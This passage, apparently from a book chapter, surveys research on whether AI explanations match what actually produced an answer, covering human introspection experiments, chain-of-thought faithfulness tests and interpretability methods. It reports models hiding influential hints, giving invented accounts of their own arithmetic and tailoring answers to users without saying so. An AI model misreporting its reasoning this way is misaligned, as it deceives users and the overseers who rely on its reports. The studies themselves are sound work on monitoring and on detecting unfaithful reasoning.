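Language models also cause trouble for this approach. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that the intentional stance is often helpful with them, but notes that their beliefs are easy to change by changing the context. Models also readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If Steve's file began by describing a stern, old-fashioned banker, the agent might refuse him and give quite different reasons, and we wouldn't know whether it believed them. This matters for detecting deception, because nobody can tell whether a system is lying without knowing what it believes. (Zerilli could set deception aside, since he thought his classifiers too simple for deceptive motives.)

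An interpretivist could reply that having reasons is a matter of degree. On this view, the agent has fairly stable reasons if the same beliefs and aims still explain its decisions when we reword the file, and few or none if we need new beliefs and aims for every wording.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that the intentional stance is only a practical strategy, and that its success isn't evidence that a model really has beliefs. This is a sensible warning to people who habitually talk as if their computers have beliefs. But Dennett must have meant more than a practical strategy, since he defined an intentional system as anything we can usefully predict from this stance. List thinks that many people will find this definition too dependent on the interpreter. He asks instead whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent, and would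 apply the same test to people and animals.

If interpretivism is right, we can understand a model by explaining it, as long as the explanation gives its reasons. If someone says the agent changed its mind because the debts weren't Steve's, anyone can see that this is a good reason, whether or not the agent feels anything. But the explanation also has to be correct. Suppose another applicant insists just as firmly that the debts listed under his name aren't his, the record shows that they are, and the agent approves his loan too. Then a better explanation of both decisions is that the agent gives in to people who complain.

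## When the stated reasons are not what decided the matter

If the bank's agent approves a loan for anyone who complains, it may still write that the evidence persuaded it. Its stated reason would then differ from the operative factor, which is whatever actually determined its conclusion. Psychologists found this mismatch in people long before anyone looked for it in machines.

### Stockings and swapped photographs

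"Telling More Than We Can Know", a 1977 paper by the American psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment they ran in a shop. They laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but from left to right they got 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. People said they chose a pair for its knit or sheerness, and nobody mentioned position. When the experimenters suggested that position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

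Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what causes their judgements, and instead infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. For example, a shopper says she likes a pair of stockings for its fine knit because that is a commonly accepted reason to like stockings.

Critics have questioned how much the experiment shows. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller complained in 1978 that such studies expect too much of people, because the researchers could see the effect of position by comparing 52 choices, while each shopper had made only one. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that position may have mattered only because it set the order in which people looked at the stockings. Suppose a shopper starts on the left and switches to each new pair if it seems at least as good as the one before. She will finish with the pair on the right, and she will be right that she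 compared quality and never thought about position. This is a good defense of her method, but she is still wrong if she says that the last pair had a finer knit.

Johansson's experiment with the swapped photographs, published in 2005, avoids some of these problems because the researchers knew which face each person had chosen. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces and used a card trick to swap the chosen face for the rejected one in three of the pairs. People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Counting everyone who later said they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26%. One man said he had made his choice because he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually picked wasn't wearing any. On average, people explained the choices they hadn't made with about as much detail and confidence as their real ones.

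Someone who hears "Why did you choose her?" may simply describe what is attractive about the picture in front of him, or be too polite to point out the mistake. The experiment also doesn't reveal what decided the original choice, so it can't show that people's explanations of their real choices were wrong. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated it, but for some choices an interviewer first helped people describe carefully how they had chosen. For those choices, people detected 80% of the swaps. So people may be able to know more about how they choose than they normally do.

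A person can sincerely state a reason, find it convincing and still miss the factor that decided the matter. But neither experiment shows that people are usually mistaken about their reasons. A man who says he took an umbrella because it was raining is probably right.

### Working and report

Many language models write step-by-step text, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. A model typically writes that the square of the third side is 25 + 144 = 169, so the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

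This text can be working that the answer depends on, like the figures someone writes down during a long multiplication. Each new piece of text depends on everything the model has written so far, so having "13" on the page can help it reach 30. The text can also be a report of how the model got its answer, which is how most readers take it. The shopper's explanation could only be a report, since she had already chosen, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it even if it is a poor report.

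TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale* describes a thought experiment that researchers at Bar-Ilan University use to illustrate the difference. A man is solving a problem at a whiteboard, but he loses his memory every ten seconds and can leave himself only one word each time. The words guide his next attempt, and he eventually solves the problem, but none of them records what he was thinking in the ten seconds before he wrote it. An observer could understand Wittgenstein's man who recites his thoughts by seeing how they led to his actions, but the words on the whiteboard may not show this connection.

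We can test whether a line of a model's reasoning affects its answer by changing that line. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example in which a woman has five apples and buys three more, and researchers change the model's step from "5 + 3 = 8" to "5 + 7 = 12". If the model carries on with 12, the rest of its answer depends on that line. It might instead notice the mistake and correct it. Or it might write that she has eight apples, as if the line had never changed, which suggests that the line had little effect on the answer.

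How much a model relies on its chain of thought seems to vary with the task. It may need written working for a hard sum but not for an easy question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that chains tend to be faithful when a model needs them to do well, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the output. They divide this into four conditions:

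1. **Causal relevance.** Each step makes a difference. If we could replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step was irrelevant.
2. **Causal dependence.** The conclusion really depends on the reasoning in the text, and the text is not a justification for a conclusion that something else produced.
3. **Completeness.** The text includes every critical cause. It need not describe each internal calculation.
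4. **Soundness.** The steps follow the appropriate standards of good reasoning, such as logic or the law.

The fourth condition, soundness, doesn't fit easily with the others. A pupil who explains that she subtracts by always taking the smaller digit from the larger is accurately reporting unsound reasoning, and her teacher needs that report. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that soundness is "not a strict requirement", since a model can itself reason incorrectly, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. To understand a mistaken reasoner, it seems better to treat soundness as a separate virtue and ask only whether the explanation describes the reasoning accurately.

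Checking a report's soundness can still help reveal that it is inaccurate. Suppose a model writes that the third side of a triangle is 16 cm, but two lines later adds 13 to the other sides and gets 30. Following the written steps would have given 33, so the model must have found the 13 in a way it did not write down.

### How researchers test a chain of thought

In an early study from 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether language models use their written chain of thought to reach their answers. They cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. The importance of the chain varied greatly from task to task. By their measure, faithfulness also rose with size in models of up to 13 billion parameters and then fell in larger ones. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) asked whether other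 models would show the same pattern, because Lanham's team had studied only one model family.

An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues report that when Lanham's team deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", the model still gave 12 as the square root of 144. The model may never have used that step. But models often have several routes to the same answer, so it may have used the step the first time and a different route once the step was deleted.

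To test whether chains of thought report what decided an answer, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the right answer was always A, and then asked a new question. TecnoAndroid imagines a quiz on the capital of Australia, with Sydney as A, Canberra as B and Melbourne as C. The model might answer Sydney and explain that it is a well-known city, without mentioning the pattern. According to Barez and colleagues, biases of this kind reduced accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the models' explanations never mentioned them. The model is a bit like the shopper, since both can describe the merits of an option they picked because of where it was.

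Turpin's study led to what researchers now call the hint test, which usually works like this:

1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example C.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. If the answer changes to B, they conclude that the hint influenced it. They set aside the questions on which it didn't.
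4. A judge, normally another language model, reads the new chain of thought and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.
5. The score is the number of acknowledgements divided by the number of influenced answers.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, switches to the hinted option on 200 of them and acknowledges the hint in 50 of those 200. Its score is 25%, but we can't conclude that three quarters of all its chains are unfaithful, because the test doesn't measure faithfulness on the other 800 questions.

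Yanda Chen and colleagues made the test well known in 2025 with *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave six kinds of hint to two models that write long chains of thought before answering. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Most of the chains therefore left out a hint that had changed the answer.

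Barez and colleagues give two reasons why it is fair to hold models to this standard, even though people failed it with the stockings. First, we can check a person's account of an important decision against documents and other evidence, whereas people often rely on a model's chain of thought without any such check. Second, it is acceptable to examine a model's internal workings in ways that would be wrong with a person. These are good reasons to want better explanations from models, but they don't show that people give better ones.

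Planted hints are artificial, but chains of thought can also be unfaithful without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Conmy and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. The arguments can't both be right, and a bias towards "yes" would explain the two answers better than either argument does. The rate was as high as 13% for some models in commercial use, but the best models of early 2025 rarely did this, with rates of 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning.

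The test with reversed questions catches only contradictions, so it misses chains of thought that simply leave out a deciding reason. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a model asked to write a timeline that includes Woodrow Wilson. The model planned the geopolitics in its chain of thought, but in 27 of 30 attempts it wrote nothing there about how it would portray Wilson. In the other three, it treated his historical neutrality as a fact without mentioning that this contradicted its instructions.

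### Whether an omission makes a chain unfaithful

The main objection to the hint test is that it counts incomplete explanations as false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, point out that a model performs a huge number of calculations at once, so any description of them in ordinary sentences must leave some out. The test could fail a chain that accurately describes part of the reasoning but doesn't mention the professor. It could also pass a chain that mentions the professor even if the hint had little effect on the answer.

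They first ran the ordinary test on three small models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. In every setting, at least 80% of the chains failed. They then replaced each failed chain with three dots and asked for the answer again. If the answer changed, the chain must have mattered. The answer changed for more than 20% of the failed chains in many settings, and for 60% with Llama-3.2-3B under one kind of hint.

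Next, the researchers asked the models the same questions many times. If a model leaves out the hint only because it is being selective, it should mention the hint on some other attempt. When the hint came from a professor, Gemma-3-4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. When they marked the hinted answer with black squares or put it in a hidden-looking label, extra attempts made little difference.

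The 90% figure is consistent with a model that rarely mentions the hint. If a model mentions it in only 13% of its chains, the chance that it does so at least once in 16 independent attempts is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. Someone reading one chain would usually learn nothing about the professor. Still, the result suggests that the model can mention the hint, which counts against the idea that it has no access to the hint's influence.

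Their third experiment is the most informative. A hint can affect the answer directly, or it can change the chain of thought, which then changes the answer. To separate the two, Zaman and Srivastava mixed questions and chains from different runs. Let the old chain be the one that the model wrote without a hint, and the new chain the one it wrote after seeing a hint for option B. Then:

direct effect = P(B with the hint and the old chain) − P(B with no hint and the old chain)

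indirect effect = P(B with no hint and the new chain) − P(B with no hint and the old chain)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the model gives B a 10% chance with no hint and its old chain. Adding the hint while keeping the old chain raises this to 30%, so the direct effect is 20 percentage points. Supplying the new chain without the hint raises it from 10% to 45%, so the indirect effect is 35 points. Much of the hint's influence would then pass through the new chain, although that chain never mentions the professor.

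Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect with the professor hint for all three small models on every task. They also found one in several tests of two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B. But Qwen's chains made the hinted answer less likely when the hint was in a label. Only 36% of the acknowledgements reported by the researchers' judge were real, but their conclusions about the failed chains still held when they kept only chains that didn't contain the words of the hint.

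So an answer can depend on the reasoning in a chain of thought that omits the hint, but the chain can still be a bad report of why the model gave that answer. Suppose the professor's opinion leads the model to write a one-sided argument for B, and that argument leads it to answer B. The answer depends on the argument, as Zaman and Srivastava say. But someone who wants to know why the model argued for B, when it had earlier argued for C, needs to know about the professor's opinion.

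Of the four conditions, such a chain may satisfy causal relevance and causal dependence but not completeness. Whether we should call it unfaithful depends on how important the omission is. The hint test picks out cases where the omitted factor changed the answer, so that factor is hard to dismiss as a detail. Lack of space doesn't always explain the omission, because Chen's team found that chains that failed were longer on average than those that passed. Zaman and Srivastava are right that one low score doesn't show that a chain is useless as an explanation, and they don't claim that all chains are faithful. Barez and colleagues accept that the test can overstate the problem, but think that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is a risk.

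### Newer models

Scores on the hint test have varied widely since then. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran it on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall. Scores ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently score higher.

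The kind of hint made a large difference. Young left out the sixth kind, which rearranges the options, from this comparison.

| What the hint claims | Answers it changed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A label attached to the question gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
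| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Models were thus least likely to acknowledge the two hints that resemble social pressure. This may be because a stolen answer key is unusual enough to mention, while agreeing with an expert or with oneself is not.

These scores are much higher than those of 2025, but the two sets aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the one by Chen's team. To explain the gap, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the developers may have updated the model and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. Within his study, a second method of judging gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the first method gave 68.3% and the second 98.9%. The first assessed whether the chain relied on the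 hint, whereas the second counted any chain that contained certain key phrases. The results can differ because a model can mention the professor and then argue as though it had reached her answer independently.

Readers who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint than those who also see the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, the models Young tested acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their answers. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93% of its chains and none of its answers. Young says that models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may just not treat it as part of what the user asked for.

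Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) report the most recent large test in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They used scenarios rather than exam questions to study what happens when a model learns about a user's outlook. In one, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model sees evidence that the user is liberal or conservative. The evidence is either in the user's own message or in something a software tool fetches for the model. It is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer them.

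In August 2026 the team reported results for 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Among answers that matched the user's outlook, they measured how often the model had written in its chain of thought that it would tailor its answer. This test is stricter than checking whether the model mentioned the user's outlook. A model that writes "the user is conservative" and then argues for the conservative side has mentioned the outlook but hasn't written that it will tailor its answer to it.

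All 15 models stated the decision more often when the evidence was in the user's message than when a tool had fetched it, and more often when it was a plain summary than when it was raw material. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Gema and colleagues also calculated how often users would meet an unexplained match, by multiplying the share of answers that matched by the share of those matching answers that didn't state the decision. If half the answers match and 60% of those state the decision, then 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all answers match without stating it. This figure was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for evidence from tools on every model.

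Telling the models to say where their information came from and how it shaped their answer did not reliably help. The gap between messages and tools shrank for seven models and grew for four. For four of the seven, it shrank mainly because the models became worse at stating the decision when the evidence was in the user's message.

Some of these answers would probably have matched the user's outlook anyway, since there were only two sides to take and between 43% and 58% of the answers matched, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem, but couldn't remove it, by using only scenarios on which the same model took no firm position without the evidence. Where the evidence made no difference, the model had no influence to report. If that happened more often with evidence from tools, it could explain part of the gap. The study therefore gives good evidence about what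 current models write in their chains, but weaker evidence about how often they leave out a factor that affected their answer.

### What readers make of visible reasoning

Researchers often treat a chain of thought as an account of how a model works. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought, most of them from mid-2024 to mid-2025. By GPT-4o's classification, 217 of the papers had a method or a claim about safety that would fail if the chain were unfaithful. Among medical papers, the proportion was 14 of 35. These counts are approximate, because when people classified 100 of the papers, their ratings were within one level of GPT-4o's on a five-level scale 80% of the time.

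Less expert readers may go further and take the text as evidence that the model understands the subject. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) describe how this could happen in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, a conceptual paper that draws on other people's studies. Their argument starts with phrases in chains of thought, such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", that people associate with someone thinking. These phrases encourage readers to see the model as a reasoner.

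That alone isn't a reason to rely on the model. Lack and colleagues observe that people think too, but there are many people whom nobody would ask to calculate a dose of medicine. Readers defer to the model only if they also believe that it knows more than they do, and many already expect computers to be precise and objective. Together, these beliefs can lead them to replace their own judgement with the model's. They may also assume that a system that does well at one task has a general ability, so a program that finds pneumonia on chest scans might seem to be good at diagnosis in general.

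The best evidence for this account comes from studies of other kinds of explanation. In one study that Lack and colleagues cite, clinicians saw a program's advice with an explanation that conflicted with known medical facts. Some remarked that "the model must know something I don't". Another study, of skin diagnosis, found that explanations made lay people more likely to follow incorrect advice, while experienced doctors resisted it better. It would be surprising if fluent written reasoning had no similar effect, but these studies don't measure how large its effect is. Lack and colleagues say that a chain of thought need not increase deference.

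They conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models to give reasons for their outputs. That seems too strong. Without reasons to examine, a reader can only accept or reject the answer, and readers sometimes discover that an answer is wrong by noticing that the argument for it is bad. Their warning is more convincing when applied to readers who can't judge the argument, such as a patient reading about a drug interaction.

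Readers may also misjudge how the steps fit together. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 people reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple arithmetic problems. The researchers had removed sentences one at a time to see which removals changed a later sentence. Participants saw the later sentence and four earlier ones, and had to pick the one whose removal had changed it. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When at least half of them chose the same answer, it was right only about 40% of the time. Neither experience with AI nor taking longer made a difference.

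One of the problems concerns James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model had written "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the correct choice for the earlier sentence that led to this was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model wrote about what it should find first. A sensible reader would probably have chosen the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint.

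This shows that readers are bad at guessing what triggers a model's next sentence, though they may still understand its argument. The model could take the facts about James in a different order and still reach 540 metres for the same reasons. If a teacher interrupted a pupil's "Right, let's see", the pupil might also start with a different fact. Still, people who read a chain of thought as a record of causes are likely to get many of those causes wrong, even when they follow every step of the arithmetic.

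### Following the argument that was at work

Someone who reads a faithful chain about the triangle learns why the model answered 30. She can work through the same steps and see that they lead to that answer. She can also predict that, if the sides were 6 cm and 8 cm, the model would find a third side of 10 cm and answer 24. If it had made a mistake, she could find the step where it went wrong and ask why that step looked right. Whether or not the model has reasons in the full sense, she understands its answer much as a good teacher understands a pupil's.

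Barez and colleagues describe how the same problem could mislead her. Suppose the question includes the false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and the model copies this into its last step without mentioning the hint. A reader who hasn't seen the hint will think the model added wrong. She may look for a bug in its arithmetic or put the mistake down to a slip, but neither explanation is right, because the model never did the addition.

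An unfaithful chain can also contain an argument that is easy to understand. Many people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and its fame makes it look like the answer. A reader who isn't persuaded can still understand how someone could come to think so, but if the model picked Sydney because it was option A, she doesn't understand why the model chose it. In Jaspers's terms, she has an interpretation. She could test it by making Canberra option A. If fame had decided the matter, the model should still choose Sydney. If the model was following the pattern, it should now choose Canberra, and it would probably explain that Canberra is the seat of government.

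That second explanation would be true and would support the right answer. For someone who only wants to know the capital of Australia, it doesn't matter that the model chose the answer for another reason. Barez and colleagues give a more serious example, in which a model copies a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook medicine. The doctor can check the justification and see that the diagnosis is right. But she may come to trust the model as she would a colleague who reasons from the textbook. With her next patient, the model may copy from a case that only looks similar and write an equally fluent justification.

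## Explaining a model from its internal workings

A doctor who suspects that a model copied its diagnosis can't find out by rereading the justification it wrote. But researchers can look inside the model and measure the numbers it computes between the question and the answer. This work, called interpretability, clearly finds causes. It is harder to say whether it can also find reasons, even if we suppose that models have them.

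### Tracing how an answer came about

A language model passes each word of a text through a series of layers, which contain many small units called neurons. A neuron's activation is the number it produces at that point. It would be convenient if one neuron stood for Texas and another for addition, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way round this problem. In a companion study, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the company Anthropic. The method works roughly like this:

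1. The researchers train a second network to imitate the output of the model's neurons. It has far more units, called features, but only a few are active at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used 30 million.
2. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. If these are mostly about Texas, they call it "Texas".
3. For a particular question, they calculate how much each active feature raised or lowered the activity of later features and the chance of the answer. They draw these influences as arrows between features, which gives an attribution graph.
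4. They remove the features and arrows that matter least, and group similar features together. With the usual settings, removing nine tenths of the features costs only about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains.
5. They return to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group of features, and check whether the answer changes as the graph implies it should.

The last step is needed because the graph describes the imitation, which could reach the model's answer in a different way. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin", as well as a shortcut that skips these steps. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features found with a similar question about Oakland, and the model answered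 "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should have made no difference.

Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those prompts they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Some of the model's activity matches no feature and appears in the graph as unexplained error. The graphs also used the model's attention, which moves information from one word to another, without explaining it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later found a way to include attention in the graphs.

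### Two accounts of 36 + 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. When the researchers asked how it got this, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. That is the method most of us learned at school. But the attribution graph shows two main paths that run side by side:

- **Rough size.** Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
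- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The model has memorised this, much as children memorise their addition tables.

The model then combines the two results to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. (Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of medium precision.) In the hint test, models left out a factor that had changed their answer, whereas here the model described a method it had not used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to do them by a separate process, so nothing made its explanation match its method.

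For ordinary sums, both accounts predict the same correct answers, and they can predict the same mistake. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 will answer 85. A model whose rough estimate was 89 instead of 92 might also answer 85, because that is the number ending in 5 closest to 89. Seeing that answer would therefore teach us little about which account is right.

The accounts predict different results when we interfere with the model. If the model carries, suppressing the 6 might change the tens digit too, since the carried 1 comes from 6 + 9. If the paths run in parallel, the last digit should change but the rough size should stay the same. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98. The 8 is what we would get from 9 + 9, as though the model had used the remaining digit twice. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending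 in 9, it answered 91, not the 92 we would get from 6 + 6, so they warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

The graph also helps predict what the model does in other tasks. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose numbering implies that the year ends in 5. The model writes 1995, but it wrote 1998 when the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s. The model's explanation of its addition, which describes carrying, doesn't show that the two tasks are connected.

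The model's explanation is still useful for some purposes. A child could learn to add from it, and it is a good guide to how the model will explain adding 47 and 38, though not to how it will add them.

### A log of beliefs and goals

Labels such as "near 92" and "ends in 5" describe what the model's states are about. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants researchers to go further and identify what a system believes and wants. Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude towards a proposition. For example, I can believe that it will rain, hope that it will, or suppose it for the sake of argument. Propositional interpretability explains an AI system in terms of states like these.

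To explain a system from its internal workings, we need to know more than which concepts are active. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. We also need to know whether the system holds a proposition as a belief or as a goal. For example, if it represents a certain group as often being refused loans, it may believe that this happens or have it as a goal.

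Chalmers's main challenge to researchers is to build a "thought logger", which would take a full description of a system's computations and print a running list of its attitudes. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with a probability of 0.8 that moving its queen to a certain square will win, adopts the goal of making that move and makes it. A more ambitious version, reason logging, would link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. Mechanism logging would instead record the internal processes responsible for each attitude.

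Suppose we had both logs for the bank's agent that dropped its objection to Steve's loan. The reason log might record that the agent judged the debts to be another man's and so stopped counting them against Steve. The mechanism log might record which features in which layers changed. Chalmers thinks the first would be more helpful to ordinary people and the second to scientists.

He expects this to be a long project and names several obstacles. Nobody has a complete theory of what makes an internal state a belief about one thing and not another. Some theories define this by what normally causes the state and others by its effects, but neither approach seems sufficient alone. What a state represents may also depend on the system's surroundings, in which case examining its internals won't be enough to determine it. A full log might also never end, because a system that believes it is raining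 arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or windy, and so on.

Existing tools have different limitations. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations, to tell whether a network playing the board game Othello represents that a given square holds a black piece. But they have to choose the proposition in advance and know when it is true. They don't need to choose features in advance, but features mostly correspond to concepts, and it isn't clear how to tell which concepts the model has combined into a proposition. Chains of thought are already written as propositions, but they may not reflect the model's actual reasoning.

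Chalmers avoids arguments about whether machines have minds by using "attitude" in a broad sense, in which even a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. This is sensible for a research programme, but it limits what we could conclude from a successful log. The log might record that one state led to another without showing that the system took the first to support the second.

### Neurons as reasons

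In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Levin Hornischer and Hannes Leitgeb offer their method as a first step towards what Chalmers wants. They treat each neuron as a reason for some propositions and against others, with a strength that we can calculate.

We begin by choosing a set of situations in which the network could be used. (The theory requires the number of situations to be a power of two.) The neuron's reasons vector, r, is the list of its activations in those situations, so r(w) is its activation in situation w. A proposition A is the set of situations in which it is true. If b(w) is the probability we gave to situation w beforehand, the neuron changes the probability of A to:

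new probability of A = (sum of e^r(w) × b(w) over the situations in A) ÷ (sum of e^r(w) × b(w) over all situations)

The strength with which the neuron counts for A is then:

strength = ½ × log(new odds of A ÷ old odds of A)

The odds of A are the probability that A is true divided by the probability that it is false. The neuron counts for A if its strength is positive and against A if its strength is negative.

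Suppose that a loan network has one neuron we want to interpret, and that we try it on four past applicants.

| Applicant | Repaid the loan | Owns a home | Neuron's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Ben | Yes | No | 1 |
| Carl | No | Yes | 0 |
| Dora | No | No | −1 |

We give each applicant a probability of ¼, so the old odds of "this applicant repaid" are 1. The values of e^r(w) for Anna, Ben, Carl and Dora are about 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37. Anna and Ben repaid, and their values add up to 10.11, while Carl's and Dora's add up to 1.37. The new odds are therefore about 7.4, and the strength is half the natural logarithm of that, which is about 1. For "this applicant owns a home", we compare the total for Anna and Carl, who own homes, with the total for Ben and Dora. The new odds are about 2.7, and the strength is about ½. So the neuron supports both propositions, but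 it supports repayment twice as strongly. This is how the method handles neurons that respond to several things. To interpret a group of neurons, we add their vectors together.

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against the right digit and pushed their activations the opposite way. The network then changed its answer for every image except some of the digit 1. Making it give one particular wrong answer was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits. They also tested the method on a small language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Altering ten of its activations reversed 97.9% of its correct "positive" answers, and a similar change reversed 98.6% of its correct "negative" ones.

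Hornischer and Leitgeb also trained a network to have stronger reasons for the right answers. On images altered to fool it, this network was right 44.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for one without this training. Both were more than 99% accurate on ordinary images. The results are encouraging, though the researchers acknowledge that bigger models and harder tasks still need to be tested.

But the formula needs only a list of numbers. If the applicants' shoe sizes varied in the same way as the neuron's activation, shoe size would count for repayment just as strongly. So the strength measures how good a sign something is for a person who can see it, which makes it more like a normative reason than a motivating one. The experiments also show that the network's answer depends on these neurons, whereas it presumably doesn't depend on shoe size. But they don't show whether the network treats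 the activation as a reason or is only moved by it.

### Turning internal states into sentences

Several methods published in 2026 describe a model's activations in ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a model together. One copy receives an activation, here a long list of numbers from one layer, and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and is trained to reconstruct the original numbers. Training adjusts both copies to make the reconstruction more accurate.

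The researchers score the reconstruction by comparing its average squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

score = 1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of guessing the average)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and theirs scored between 0.6 and 0.8. However, a high score doesn't show that the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does. Similarly, in Grandy's party example, we can tell which man Paul means by "the man with a martini", although the man is drinking water.

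So the descriptions need other checks, and the easiest is to compare them with the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations. For example, a description might correctly identify the topic as Korean historical records but include a source the text never mentions. Claims that recurred in the descriptions at several neighbouring words were also more likely to be true.

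*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes a more demanding check that measures what each claim contributes, by changing one claim at a time and seeing how much worse the reconstruction becomes. It also warns that the two copies may develop a private code, in which a phrase helps the second copy but doesn't mean what it appears to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning.

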